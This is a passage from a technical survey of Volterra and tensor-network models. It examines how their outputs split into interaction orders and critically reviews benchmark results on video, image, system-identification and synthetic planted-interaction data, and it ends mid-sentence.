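h² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂²x₃²

These three terms have degrees two, three and four, and interaction orders one, three and two. If all the inputs equal 1, the linear branch outputs 2 and the quadratic branch outputs 4, but orders one, two and three each contribute 2. The branches still describe how the second filter combines its inputs, but those inputs are no longer pixels.

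Each second-order layer can double the degree, so L layers can reach degree 2^L. Roheda and Krim instead give 2^(2^(L−1)), which is correct for one and two layers but too high for three or more. Their formula gives 16 instead of 8 for three layers, and 2¹²⁸ instead of 256 for the eight layers they use on each video stream. With third-order layers, the maximum degree is 3^L.

The values can grow just as quickly. Roheda and Krim prove that bounded inputs give bounded outputs if the absolute weights in each layer have a finite sum, but any finite set of weights meets that condition. Suppose the inputs are at most 1, and the absolute weights add up to 1 in each layer's linear part and 1 in its quadratic part. The largest possible value is then 2 after one layer, 6 after two, 42 after three, and about 10⁵² after eight.

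One can still separate the output of a stacked network by degree if the layers are its only nonlinear parts. Multiplying every input by a number t multiplies each term of degree k by t^k. A four-layer, second-order network has terms up to degree 16, so running it at 17 different values of t gives enough equations to solve for the contribution of each degree, although rounding errors become a problem at high degrees. This method groups terms by degree, so x₂²x₃² counts as degree four even though it involves only two features.

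Yun and colleagues instead interpret the whole network geometrically. Each filter approximates a smooth function near some point, much as a Taylor polynomial does, and the network joins many of these local approximations. Their proof joins them by multiplying each one by a weight that varies with the input and equals zero outside that approximation's region. Like a ReLU, such a weight cannot be a polynomial, so kVNN layers can only approximate it. The theorem establishes that a good enough network exists, but it doesn't help find the regions in a trained network.

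### What the video results measure

The main test for these networks is UCF101, a collection of 13,320 video clips showing 101 kinds of action. Yun and colleagues used two streams, one for colour frames and one for optical flow, which records the motion between frames. They compared kVNN with the original Volterra Neural Network (VNN) and with Kervolution, which also puts kernels into convolutions but doesn't give each power its own parameters.

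| Network | Parameters | Computation (GFLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VNN | 12.4M | 28.48 | 86.16% |
| Small Kervolution | 7.2M | 15.31 | 84.77% |
| Small kVNN, second-order | 7.7M | 15.96 | 86.51% |
| Small kVNN, third-order | 12.2M | 28.14 | 90.02% |
| Large VNN | 27.1M | 35.25 | 90.28% |
| Large Kervolution | 17.1M | 19.21 | 87.61% |
| Large kVNN, second-order | 17.8M | 19.86 | 91.17% |
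| Large kVNN, third-order | 29.1M | 35.18 | 92.67% |

Adding cubic branches to the small network improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but this doesn't show that recognising actions takes three-way interactions. The small network has four blocks per stream, so even with second-order filters it can reach degree 16 if each block contains one such layer. Both versions can therefore represent three-way products. The third-order version also has 58% more parameters and uses 76% more computation. Adding depth worked better than adding cubic branches, since the large second-order network was more accurate than the small third-order one and used less computation.

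The comparison with Kervolution is more relevant to the design. A kernel such as (x·w + 1)² also contains linear and quadratic parts, but the same weights determine both. Second-order kVNN was 1.7 points more accurate than Kervolution in the small network and 3.6 points more accurate in the large one, with only slightly more parameters. This suggests that separate branches help a network learn.

The VNN rows are less reliable. Their accuracies match, to two decimal places, those Roheda and Krim reported for networks with 8.2 and 10.1 million parameters, even though Yun and colleagues say they implemented every model on the same backbone. They may have copied the accuracies from the earlier paper.

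All these numbers measure accuracy and efficiency, not whether a person understands a Volterra network better than an ordinary one. The same is true of the other kVNN experiments, such as one on removing noise from images, where a shallower kVNN with a third fewer parameters slightly outperformed the original network.

Roheda and Krim's comparison of ways to combine the two streams comes closer to a finding about interactions. Averaging the streams' predictions gave 85.79%, and concatenating their features gave 82.31%. A Volterra filter that could multiply colour features by motion features gave 90.28%. They conclude that colour and motion information are nonlinearly related. That is plausible, but the filter also multiplied features within each stream and added parameters. A fairer test would remove only the products between streams. Even that test would not identify which pixels interact,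 because the features being multiplied are already high-degree polynomials.

### When the kernels are what the engineer wants

In system identification, engineers fit a model to the measured inputs and outputs of a physical system, often to learn how the system works. With a Volterra model, they can study the coefficients of each order directly. The coefficients are easier to study here than with images because the features are usually values of one signal at different times, so the second-order coefficients form a surface over two time delays that an engineer can plot.

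Worden, Rogers and Preston (2025), in *Machine-learning perspectives on Volterra system identification*, describe a similar plot for frequencies. A resonance curve shows how strongly a linear structure responds to vibration at each frequency, and its second-order counterpart shows how strongly a nonlinear structure responds to each pair of frequencies. For example, a bridge that resonates at 20 Hz might also respond strongly to simultaneous vibrations at 8 and 12 Hz, because multiplying the two vibrations produces a component at the sum of their frequencies. Here the order-two part does help explain the structure's behaviour, because it identifies a combination of inputs that could cause trouble. But this kind of analysis has usually stopped at the first three orders.

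A simple mechanism can also need a Volterra series with infinitely many orders. Worden and colleagues give the example of Duffing's equation, which describes a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term, k₃y³, where y is the displacement. Cubing the linear response produces a third-order response. This adds to the displacement, so cubing the displacement again produces fifth-order terms, and so on through all the odd orders. Feedback raises the degree here just as stacking layers does in a network. Duffing's equation is much easier to understand than its Volterra series.

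If a system really is second-order, its kernel can be very informative. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) tests models that summarise a signal's history as coefficients of polynomials. On an artificial system with only a second-order kernel, a Volterra output layer learned the task and revealed which pairs of time delays interact. An ordinary network with one hidden layer also learned the task, but more slowly and without displaying the kernel. However, Worden and colleagues note that Wray and Green, who devised this test system, had already shown how to calculate Volterra kernels from a neural network's weights.

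Tensor networks make it possible to fit much higher orders. Batselier, Chen and Wong (2016), in *Tensor Network alternating linear scheme for MIMO Volterra system identification*, store all the kernels in one tensor train. Every core in the train receives the same list, the constant 1 and all the recent inputs, so the number of cores sets the maximum degree. They fit one or two cores at a time, holding the others fixed, so each step is a small linear problem. For an artificial system of degree ten with seven input values, the full tensor has about 1.07 billion entries, but fitting the train took 1.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

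Reading the kernels from this train requires care because many tensors describe the same system. A term 4x₁x₂ could come from entries of 2 for x₁x₂ and 2 for x₂x₁, or from 100 and −96. Batselier and colleagues show that averaging these duplicate entries makes the coefficients unique, provided the inputs are varied enough and there are at least as many measurements as distinct coefficients. Their own degree-ten example has too few measurements, since they fitted its 19,448 distinct coefficients to 700 measurements. The fitted train predicted the next 4,300 outputs almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that its kernels were correct.

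More assumptions about the kernels can make up for limited data. In *A Fully Probabilistic Tensor Network for Regularized Volterra System Identification*, Kilic and Batselier (2025) modelled the water level in a pair of connected tanks, using the last 100 values of the pump signal and products of up to three of them. Their model is a sum of components, each a product of three weighted sums. During fitting, it learns how strongly to shrink the weights for each time delay and how many components to keep, which was two or three of the initial 20. Learning the shrinkage for each delay reduced the prediction error from 0.69 to 0.51. It also made the weights fade as the delay increased, as one would expect if older inputs affect the water level less. Without it, some weights grew with the delay. The true kernels for these tanks are unknown, so the fitted weights cannot be checked against them.

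Some shortcuts improve predictions but make the kernels less trustworthy. The computation required by the faster method of Batselier and colleagues grows with the sixth power of the number of input signals, so doubling the inputs multiplies it by up to 64. Khoshnan and colleagues instead fit many models to small subsets of the inputs and average their predictions. They show that each model's coefficients shift to make up for missing inputs that correlate with the ones it has, an effect they call "baking". If the output is x₁x₂, and x₂ equals 0.8x₁ plus independent noise with mean zero, a model that receives only x₁ will learn 0.8x₁². This is the best prediction it can make from x₁, but it represents an interaction between two features as a curved effect of one.

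Other Volterra models are small enough to inspect in full. Tarafdar's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, estimates temperature and humidity at different heights in the atmosphere from microwave measurements. The temperature model has 528 parameters and a typical error of 1.15 K, and the humidity model has 384 parameters and a typical error of 0.61 grams of water vapour per cubic metre. Both explain about 99% of the variation in 28,052 new profiles. They combine a linear Volterra kernel, written in terms of wavelets (short waves that pick out detail at different scales), with ratios of polynomials. A ratio of polynomials generally can't be written as a finite sum of products, so these models are small partly because they give up the exact split into orders.

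## Measuring the contribution of each order in trained networks

Convy and Whaley applied their procedure for separating the orders to tensor networks that recognise images of digits and clothing. The networks' accuracy kept improving until the sum included products of thirty to fifty pixels. But new networks limited to products of at most eight pixels did about as well.

### Keeping count of the features

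A tensor train makes a prediction by multiplying the matrices A_k = G_k[0] + x_kG_k[1]. To separate the orders, put a marker t next to each feature:

A_k(t) = G_k[0] + t·x_kG_k[1]

A product of j features then carries the factor t^j. Multiplying all the matrices gives a polynomial in t, and its t^j term is the contribution of order j. A program doesn't have to assign the marker t a value, because it can store a separate running row for each power of t.

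Take the review model with only two features, "like" and "not". It fits into this train:

- G₁[0] = [1 0] and G₁[1] = [0 1]
- G₂[0] = [0.1; 2.0] and G₂[1] = [−0.5; −3.0]

Both features equal 1 in "I did not like it". The ordinary calculation adds the two halves of each core and then multiplies [1 1] by [−0.4; −1.0], which gives −1.4. The entry −0.4 already mixes the constant, 0.1, with the coefficient of "not", −0.5, and no later step can separate them. Keeping the halves apart gives:

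- Order 0: [1 0] × [0.1; 2.0] = 0.1
- Order 1: [1 0] × [−0.5; −3.0] + [0 1] × [0.1; 2.0] = −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5
- Order 2: [0 1] × [−0.5; −3.0] = −3.0

The total is still −1.4. Order one has two parts because the single feature can come from either core.

Convy and Whaley state the method for any tensor network. They give every array an extra index, the degree index, which counts the features multiplied together so far. The feature map [1, x] becomes the matrix [1 0; 0 x], with the constant in row 0 and the feature in row 1. To combine two arrays, the method multiplies every slice of one by every slice of the other and adds the results that have the same total degree, as in polynomial multiplication. It therefore also works for tree tensor networks, which combine the features in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single tensor at the top produces the output.

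The extra bookkeeping takes time. After k features, the program has k + 1 running rows and multiplies each by two matrices. For a chain of 64 features, that comes to about 4,200 row-by-matrix multiplications, compared with 63 in the ordinary calculation. This count grows with the square of the chain's length. If only orders up to ten matter, the program can discard everything higher and keep at most 11 rows, so the count grows in proportion to the chain's length.

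Individual steps take more computation in a tree than in a chain. The last step of a tree combines two halves of 32 features each, so it pairs 33 slices with 33 others, whereas the last step of a chain pairs 64 with two. The method was still fast enough to use during training. One pass through the training images took 29 seconds for a ring with orders up to ten and 18 seconds for a tree with orders up to eight, compared with 2 and 3 seconds for the ordinary versions. A convolutional network took 23 seconds.

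*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* gets the same numbers without working on the cores directly. It runs the model several times, multiplying every feature by a different value of t each time. This method separates degrees in a stacked Volterra network, and here it also separates orders because no feature repeats within a product. In the two-feature example, t = 0, 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.1, −1.4 and −4.4. Half the difference between the last two is 1.5, the order-one contribution. Their average minus 0.1 is −3.0, the order-two contribution.

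With 64 features, this takes 65 runs of the model. Using complex values of t spaced evenly around a circle avoids most of the rounding errors.

*Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis* (2017) had earlier given an algorithm for a related measure, the share of the output's variance due to each order. These shares cannot be negative, so they cannot cancel each other out. But their standard definition assumes that the features vary independently, which is not true of neighbouring pixels.

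### Forty trained networks

Convy and Whaley used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two standard collections of greyscale images with ten classes each. They rescaled the pixel values of the 8×8 images to run from −0.5 to 0.5, which made the calculations more stable. For each collection, they trained ten tensor rings and ten tree networks from different random starting values, all with bond dimension 20. Each network had ten outputs, one for each class, and training pushed the correct class's output towards 1 and the others towards 0. They trained the networks in the ordinary way and then carried out the decomposition on the test images.

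The size of an order is the sum of the absolute values of its contributions to the ten outputs, averaged over the images. The constant term had a size of about 0.1. The sizes rose to a peak at higher orders and then fell, and the contributions above order 45 were usually a tiny fraction of the earlier ones. The peak was between 0.1 and 1 in the digit networks, at around orders 10 to 15, and between 100 and 10,000 in the clothing networks, at around orders 17 to 23.

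The final outputs need to be roughly between 0 and 1, so contributions in the thousands have to cancel almost perfectly. That sounds like a strange thing for training to produce, but it happens easily in a model that computes its output by repeated multiplication. Consider

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x₂₀)

This is a tensor train of bond dimension 1. If every feature equals 0.5, the output is about 0.000001. Multiplying out the brackets gives contributions that alternate in sign, the largest being about +606 from order six and −606 from order seven. With 64 such factors, the largest contribution comes from order 21, which is within the range for the clothing networks. The trained networks are more complicated than this, but the example shows that even a simple function can have huge contributions from the middle orders.

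The peak in the digit networks is also weak evidence about digits. Suppose all the coefficients were independent random numbers of the same typical size, and every pixel were either −0.5 or 0.5. The number of products grows with the order up to order 32, but each product gets smaller, so the typical contribution would be largest at orders 12 and 13, where the trained networks also peak.

Networks of the same type, trained on the same images, sometimes had contributions that differed by a factor of 10 or even 100, even though their accuracies differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. So the data leave the sizes of the contributions largely undetermined, and a profile from one trained network may reflect its random starting values more than the images.

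Because size is a poor guide to importance, Convy and Whaley also measured accuracy. For each j, they added up the contributions from order zero to order j and used the sum to classify the test images.

| | MNIST, ring | MNIST, tree | Fashion-MNIST, ring | Fashion-MNIST, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with orders up to 4 | 70.8% | 61% | 25% | 21% |
| Accuracy with orders up to 10 | 88% | 74% | 28% | 24% |
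| Accuracy with all 64 orders | 98.31% | 98.49% | 82.73% | 83.43% |
| Order at which accuracy levels off | 31 | 38 | 44 | 54 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The clothing networks get most of their accuracy from orders above ten, and the tree for digits barely improves between orders six and ten before improving again. Convy and Whaley compare these results with the sizes of the contributions and find that even contributions of around 0.001 can improve accuracy.

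However, accuracy may keep improving at high orders only because large contributions have not finished canceling, so the point where it levels off is not evidence that a product of 54 pixels contains information about clothing. If large contributions cancel, stopping the sum partway leaves a remainder that outweighs everything else. In the example with 20 factors, the running total at order six is still over 200, although the output is practically zero.

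Convy and Whaley also classified images using one order's contribution alone. Only the first few orders did noticeably better than guessing. In the networks trained on clothing images, only orders one and two exceeded 12% accuracy. They conclude that the higher orders learned to correct the running total from the lower ones.

That is plausible, but this test can miss useful information. A classifier picks the class with the largest output. Suppose order 20 adds 100 to the output for "sandal" on every image, and order 21 subtracts it. Classifying with order 20 alone would label every image a sandal and score 10%, even if smaller variations in its contribution distinguished the other classes very well. A fairer test would first subtract each order's average contribution, or train a simple classifier on each order's ten outputs.

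### Training on chosen orders only

Training a network with all 64 orders does not require its first four to be useful on their own. To find out what those orders can do, Convy and Whaley trained new networks with the degree index in place and let only chosen orders contribute to the output. The cores are the same size as before, so the number of trained parameters does not change.

They tried every maximum order from one to ten, again with ten networks for each. The table compares these new tree networks with the low-order parts of the full tree networks.

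| Orders included | MNIST, part of full tree | MNIST, trained on these orders | Fashion-MNIST, part of full tree | Fashion-MNIST, trained on these orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 21.7% | 84.76% | 17.8% | 71.63% |
| Up to 2 | 42% | 96.39% | 21.0% | 80.09% |
| Up to 3 | 53% | 98.03% | 23.2% | 82.26% |
| Up to 4 | 61% | 98.36% | 21% | 82.78% |
| Up to 6 | 71% | 98.51% | 22% | 83.18% |
| Up to 8 | 72% | 98.57% | 22% | 83.37% |
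| Up to 10 | 74% | 98.54% | 24% | 83.31% |
| All 64 | 98.49% | n/a | 83.43% | n/a |

With orders up to eight, the restricted tree has access to about 5.1 billion products, or one in every 3.6 billion of those available to the full tree. It still did slightly better on digits, with 98.57% against 98.49%. This difference may not be meaningful, because it is only eight of the 10,000 test images and a maximum order of eight was the best of ten tried. But every maximum from six to ten beat the full tree's average. On clothing, the restricted tree was 0.06 points worse, which is within the margin of error. Results for rings were similar. With orders up to ten, the restricted ring matched the full ring on digits at 98.31% and came within 0.13 points of it on clothing.

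Overfitting could explain why removing nearly all the products helps, since the full networks may learn accidental details of the training images. Alternatively, the coupling between coefficients may degrade the low-order ones. Accuracy on the training images would help to distinguish the two, since overfitting should make the full network better there and coupling should not. Convy and Whaley report only test accuracy and leave the question open.

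They also trained ordinary polynomial models, in which every product has its own freely chosen coefficient. This removes the tensor network from the comparison and shows how well low orders perform by themselves.

| Model | Products available | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, order 1 | 65 | 84.7% | 71.35% |
| Polynomial, up to pairs | 2,081 | 96.47% | 80.20% |
| Polynomial, up to triples | 43,745 | 98.13% | 82.32% |
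| Polynomial, up to quadruples | 679,121 | 98.46% | 82.33% |
| Tree, orders up to 8 | 5.1 billion | 98.57% | 83.37% |
| Full tree | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 98.49% | 83.43% |
| Convolutional network | not a sum of products | 99.27% | 86.64% |

Pairs make the biggest difference, reducing the error rate on digits from about 15% to 3.5%. Triples reduce it to 1.9% and quadruples to 1.5%, the same as the full tree. On clothing, quadruples don't improve the polynomial model, but a tree with orders up to four does about half a point better. The tree has about 250,000 trained parameters, while the polynomial needs a separate set of 679,121 coefficients for each of the ten classes. Sharing parameters between products seems to protect the tree from overfitting. Convy and Whaley conclude that including higher orders with constrained coefficients is better than stopping at low orders with unconstrained ones, at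 least up to a point.

The convolutional network makes about half as many mistakes on digits as any of the other models. (The paper reports its accuracy as 99.27% in the results table but 99.09% in the text.) Unlike the other models, it applies the same weights at different positions in the image, and because of its activation functions, it has no exact list of orders to compare with theirs. Its lower error rate therefore does not imply that digits require more interaction orders.

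*A block-sparse Tensor Train Format for sample-efficient high-dimensional Polynomial Regression* (2021) presented a tensor train that contains only polynomials of a chosen degree, although Convy and Whaley later described order-restricted tensor networks as absent from the earlier literature. The format fixes blocks of each core at zero, so that every entry of the running row holds terms of one known degree. The linear model in two-by-two matrices is a small example. The orders are less tightly coupled in this format than in Convy and Whaley's networks, because each degree has its own entries in the cores, whereas their networks use the same cores for every order.

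*A comparison study of supervised learning techniques* (2024) recommends the block-sparse format because ordinary tensor trains include terms of high mixed degree, which can cause numerical instability when the target function has a limited degree. For example, contributions of 10,000 may have to cancel to leave a number below 1.

### Orders a network uses and orders a task needs

A trained network uses an order if removing that order's contribution makes its predictions worse. A task needs an order if no network of the same kind can do as well without it, which can be tested by training new networks that leave it out. On MNIST, the full tree uses orders up to about 38, but the task needs little beyond order four.

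This gap is possible because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose pixel 1 is in a corner that is blank in every image, so that x₁ is always −0.5. Then −2x₁ always equals 1, and the order-two product −2x₁x₃ always equals x₃. A network could therefore compute

x₃ + 1000(x₃ + 2x₁x₃)

The expression in brackets is zero for every image, so the network makes exactly the same predictions as x₃ alone. But its order-one contribution is 1001x₃ and its order-two contribution is −1000x₃. Removing order two would multiply the output by 1,001. This network uses order two heavily, for a task that only needs order one. (If blank pixels had the value 0 instead, the product 2x₁x₃ would vanish, so these profiles depend on how the pixels are centred.)

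Training cannot remove such terms by itself, because the training error depends only on the total output. A penalty on the size of each order's contribution would discourage them, and the degree index would make that penalty easy to compute.

The same reasoning explains Convy and Whaley's strangest result. They trained networks whose output used products of only one order. A tree restricted to products of exactly nine pixels reached 98.49% on digits, the same as the full tree, and one restricted to products of exactly four pixels reached 98.39%. A network can turn a four-pixel product into a nine-pixel one by multiplying in five pixels that are always blank and adjusting the coefficient to compensate, so the nine-pixel result doesn't show that recognising a digit is essentially a nine-way interaction.

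On clothing images, the single-order trees were most accurate at order five, with 81.51%, and fell to 79.4% at order ten. Clothes fill more of the frame than digits do, so these networks may have had fewer blank pixels to use. It is easier to show that an order is needed when every combination of feature values can occur, because then no features are constant, as blank pixels are, and only one set of coefficients gives the right outputs.

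Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, studied a case of this kind in which the features describe a training set. Each feature is 1 if the set includes a particular group of examples and 0 if it doesn't. The output is the performance of a model trained on that set. In their main experiment, they divided the examples into 24 groups and trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each of many combinations of these groups.

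The transformer had to follow chains of three additions in which a symbol stood for each amount. Two of the symbols in each chain appeared only in certain groups, and three interchangeable groups taught each of these symbols. Ideally, then, the transformer succeeds if its training set includes at least one group from each three:

[1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)] × [1 − (1 − x₄)(1 − x₅)(1 − x₆)]

When all six groups are present, the terms of orders two to six in this formula contribute 9, −18, 15, −6 and 1, which add up to 1. The cancellation comes from the rule rather than from training, because no other multilinear formula matches the rule on every combination. Yet the rule is simple, and a tensor train of bond dimension 2 can represent it if the three groups for each symbol are next to each other.

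Heidari and colleagues compared several models that predict the transformer's performance from 1,024 combinations, and measured the error as a fraction of the variance. A polynomial with orders up to three had an error of 0.342. A method based on Convy and Whaley's decomposition, which fits polynomials with orders up to six and then converts them to tensor trains, had an error of 0.269. An ordinary tensor train with no limit on the order had an error of 0.071. Restricting the order therefore appears to increase the error substantially here, although it did not hurt performance on digits.

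But the comparison with the converted polynomials mixes the effect of the order limit with that of sharing parameters during training. A polynomial with orders up to six in 24 features has 190,051 coefficients, far too many to determine from 1,024 measurements, and converting it to a tensor train afterwards may not correct the resulting errors. The ordinary tensor train benefited from shared parameters throughout training. Training a tensor train directly with orders up to six, as Convy and Whaley did for images, would separate the two effects.

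In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues did train a tensor train with a built-in limit of order three. It predicted how well a language model would answer questions when given a prompt with four worked examples, chosen from 500. Only four features can equal 1 at a time, so no order above four can contribute. With the 500 examples in random order along the chain, the limited and unlimited trains had almost identical errors: 0.1685 and 0.1680 on coin-flip puzzles, and 0.2761 and 0.2758 on school maths problems. With the examples arranged by meaning, the limited train failed on the maths problems, with an average error of 1.15. The limit therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the task depends little on high orders, but it does not guarantee that training will succeed.

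### Looking inside one order

A network that uses orders up to 50 may be less complex than that range suggests. Those orders contain roughly 10¹⁹ products, but Convy and Whaley warn that their method can only add or remove an entire order at once. The decomposition would look the same whether the network relied on all the products in each order or only a small fraction. They suggest dividing each order into meaningful parts in future work.

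Heidari and colleagues provide one such division, by feature. They add up the coefficients of all the products of each order that contain a particular feature. For a tensor train, this means fixing that feature's core at G_k[1] and counting the other features with an extra index, much as before. In the three-word review model, where every feature equals 1 in "I did not really like it", the sums are:

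| Word | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| like | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| not | −0.5 | −3.3 | 0.2 |
| really | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

This is more informative than the order contributions alone. Swapping the coefficients of the pairs ("like", "not") and ("like", "really") reversed the meaning of the model but left every order contribution unchanged. It does change the order-two sums for "not" and "really", which become 0.7 and −3.3.

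But the row for "like" stays the same. Its order-two sum of −2.0 combines −3.0 for "like" with "not" and 1.0 for "like" with "really", and swapping these two values does not change the total. Heidari and colleagues point out that coefficients of the same order can cancel completely in these sums, so a zero does not prove that a feature has no interactions. In an 8×8 image, each pixel belongs to 63 pairs, 1,953 triples and 39,711 quadruples, so its sums can include many terms that cancel.

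## Tests on data with known or independently measured interactions

Nobody knows which products of pixels a digit classifier should contain, so its decomposition cannot be checked against a correct answer. Researchers therefore use data generated from interactions they chose, or measure the interactions in real data with a second method. Most of these tests score only the model's predictions. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) also examined the learned terms, and found models that predicted about equally well but differed widely in which interactions they contained.

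### Twenty planted products of six features

In 2016, Novikov and colleagues tested Exponential Machines on artificial data with 30 features, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. They picked 20 sets of six features, multiplied the features in each set, gave each product a random weight between −1 and 1, and added up the weighted products. They trained on 100,000 examples and tested on another 100,000. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

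Knowing five of the six features in a product does not help predict its value, because the sixth is equally likely to keep the sign or flip it. A model limited to low-order interactions therefore has essentially nothing to learn.

The main competitor was the factorization machine, which Steffen Rendle introduced in 2010. It is common in recommender systems and online advertising. It gives each feature i a vector vᵢ of k trained numbers, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is vᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + … + vᵢₖvⱼₖ. Higher-order versions multiply entries from three or more vectors in the same way. The coefficients are coupled, as in a tensor train, but the features don't have to be arranged in a sequence.

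| Model | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.50 | 0.4 seconds |
| ReLU network | 0.50 | 47 seconds |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 21 seconds |
| Support vector machine, sixth-degree | 0.56 | 68 minutes |
| Factorization machine, second-order | 0.50 | 11 minutes |
| Factorization machine, sixth-order | 0.57 | 9 minutes |
| Factorization machine, sixth-order | 0.86 | 1.7 hours |
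| Factorization machine, sixth-order | 0.96 | 10.8 hours |
| Exponential Machine, bond dimension 3 | 0.79 | 1 minute |
| Exponential Machine, bond dimension 8 | 0.85 | 31 minutes |
| Exponential Machine, bond dimension 16 | 0.96 | 13.6 hours |

The best Exponential Machine tied with the best factorization machine, and a small Exponential Machine did surprisingly well after a minute. The sixth-degree support vector machine can also use every product of six features, but there are 593,775 such products and only 100,000 training examples. Access to the right interaction order was not enough without a way to share parameters between products.

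The neural networks scored 0.50 because they failed to learn the function, even though a network of their size can represent it. The product of six features that are −1 or +1 depends only on their sum, which has seven possible values, so six ReLUs and a constant can compute it exactly. All 20 products would need 120 ReLUs, which would fit in one layer of the 128 units that Novikov and colleagues allowed. The networks also trained for under a minute, while the winners trained for more than ten hours. As a comparison with neural networks, the result is now only of historical interest.

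An AUC of 0.96 is good evidence that the Exponential Machine learned many of the planted products. The features are independent, so no other product can substitute for a planted one, unlike in digit images, where products with blank pixels can. But the model can't have recovered the formula exactly, because that requires a bond dimension of about 20. Nearly every planted product has features on both sides of the middle of the chain, and each of these products needs its own entry in the running row.

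Novikov and colleagues report only the predictions, although they could have computed all the sixth-order coefficients and checked whether the 20 largest belonged to the planted products.

Novikov and colleagues started from a fitted linear model because training had stalled on an HIV dataset with 160 features. On a car dataset with 21 features, random starting values only slowed training. Starting from a linear model with random coefficients worked as well as starting from a fitted one. On the planted data, a linear model does no better than guessing, so a linear start can't have helped by being partly right. This fits their suggestion that training stalls or slows because high-order terms dominate early on.

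The Exponential Machine's one recommender test gave little sign that interactions mattered. The task was to predict which film ratings in the MovieLens 100K dataset were five stars. The Exponential Machine had an AUC of 0.784, and logistic regression, which has no interactions, had 0.782.

### Planted terms of three orders

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested the Residual Tensor Train on data that combined first-, second- and third-order terms. Each example consisted of three vectors of d random numbers. The target was a randomly weighted sum of the entries of the first vector, all products of an entry from the first with one from the second, and all products with one entry from each of the three. The comparison models were a plain tensor train, which has only third-order terms here, and linear regression. The Residual Tensor Train had the smallest prediction error and linear regression the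 largest, and the gaps widened as d increased from 1 to 40.

That ranking is expected, given the interaction orders each model contains. The widening gaps are less informative, because the target varies about 60 to 100 times as much at d = 40 as at d = 1, and the errors are not adjusted for this. At d = 40, the target has 64,000 third-order terms, which account for at least 90% of its variance.

Good predictions in this test would not imply correct coefficients either. Both tensor trains had a bond dimension of 20, but a random 40×40×40 array of coefficients requires 40, so neither model could have represented the planted third-order terms exactly, however much data it had.

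The Residual Tensor Train also has terms that the target lacks, such as products of the first and third vectors. If the model recovered the target, the coefficients of these terms should have gone to zero. This would have been simple to check, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether it happened.

They also tried two small datasets. The first, Boston Housing, is used to predict house prices in 506 districts from 13 features, such as the crime rate. The second is used to predict how accurately each of 107 simulated sensor networks locates its sensors, based on four features. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test data that each model explains.

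| Model | Boston Housing | Sensor localization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.654 | 0.715 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.779 | 0.591 |
| Best linear model with a penalty on coefficients | 0.673 | 0.721 |
| Best quadratic model with such a penalty | 0.848 | 0.619 |
| ReLU network | 0.829 | 0.704 |
| Residual Tensor Train | 0.864 | 0.736 |

Quadratic models did better on house prices, and linear models did better on sensors. The sensor features may still interact. A quadratic model can set its extra coefficients to zero, so if it does worse than a linear model on new data, it has overfitted. With only 74 training examples, that could happen even if the interactions were real. The best order depends on the amount of data as well as the task.

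The Residual Tensor Train came first on both the housing and sensor data, but by less than 0.02, and the sensor test set has only 33 examples. Measuring how much each interaction order contributed would have shown whether the model relied on feature pairs for houses and single features for sensors, which is the kind of information the decomposition is meant to provide.

### Learned strengths and mutual information

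Mazzetto and colleagues compared the interactions in their trained model, tensorFM, with a separate measurement. The model is a factorization machine with learned interaction strengths.

Mazzetto and colleagues began with a planted test, in which three features had 20 possible values each and every one of the 8,000 combinations got a random positive or negative label. The labels depend mostly on third-order interactions, but not entirely, as their description implies. By chance, some values and some pairs of values get more positive labels than others. Of the 7,999 independent coefficients needed to describe such a table of labels, 57 belong to single features and 1,083 to pairs. On average these lower orders carry 14% of the variance, enough for an AUC of about 0.72.

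The third-order tensorFM scored 0.704 and the best competitor 0.720. Neither score is evidence that the model learned a three-way interaction. A lookup table would have scored 1, because the million examples include each combination about 125 times.

With four planted features, a tensorFM with a maximum order of three had the best AUC, 0.647, even though it can't contain a four-way product. A harder version of the test added irrelevant features, for 100 features in total. There, raising tensorFM's maximum order from three to four improved the AUC from 0.639 to 0.656 on the four-way data but not on the three-way data, where it fell from 0.689 to 0.685. This fits the planted orders, though the larger model also had more parameters per order.

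For their test on real data, Mazzetto and colleagues used COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records with 14 features, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The best tensorFM, with orders up to three, had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.839 for logistic regression. They also calculated the average size of each learned interaction and found a correlation of 0.40 with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a group of features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Of the 36 triples with the strongest learned interactions, more than 40% were also among the 36 with the most mutual information. Two random lists would share about 10%, since 14 features form 364 triples.

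The agreement is hard to interpret, because mutual information includes the effects of individual features as well as interactions. Suppose a person's number of earlier offences were the only feature that predicted reoffending. All 78 triples containing that feature would have high mutual information, even though no features interacted. A model that correctly learned no interactions would do badly in this comparison.

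Sample size is another problem. The 14 features have 204 values in total, so some triples probably have thousands of possible combinations, but there are only 4,098 training records. Mutual information estimated from so few records is too high, especially for features with many values. A better measure would include only the information that a triple adds beyond its pairs.

### The same predictions from different components

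Park and colleagues' model, ANOVA-TPNN, is a sum of products of learned curves, each a function of one feature. They call the part of the output that depends on a particular set of features a component. Each curve averages zero over the data, which makes the split into components unique.

They compared it with two other networks that have a separate component for every feature and every pair of features. A neural additive model trains one network per component, and a neural basis model builds all the components from a shared set of networks. Neither imposes the zero-average condition.

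One of their three planted functions was

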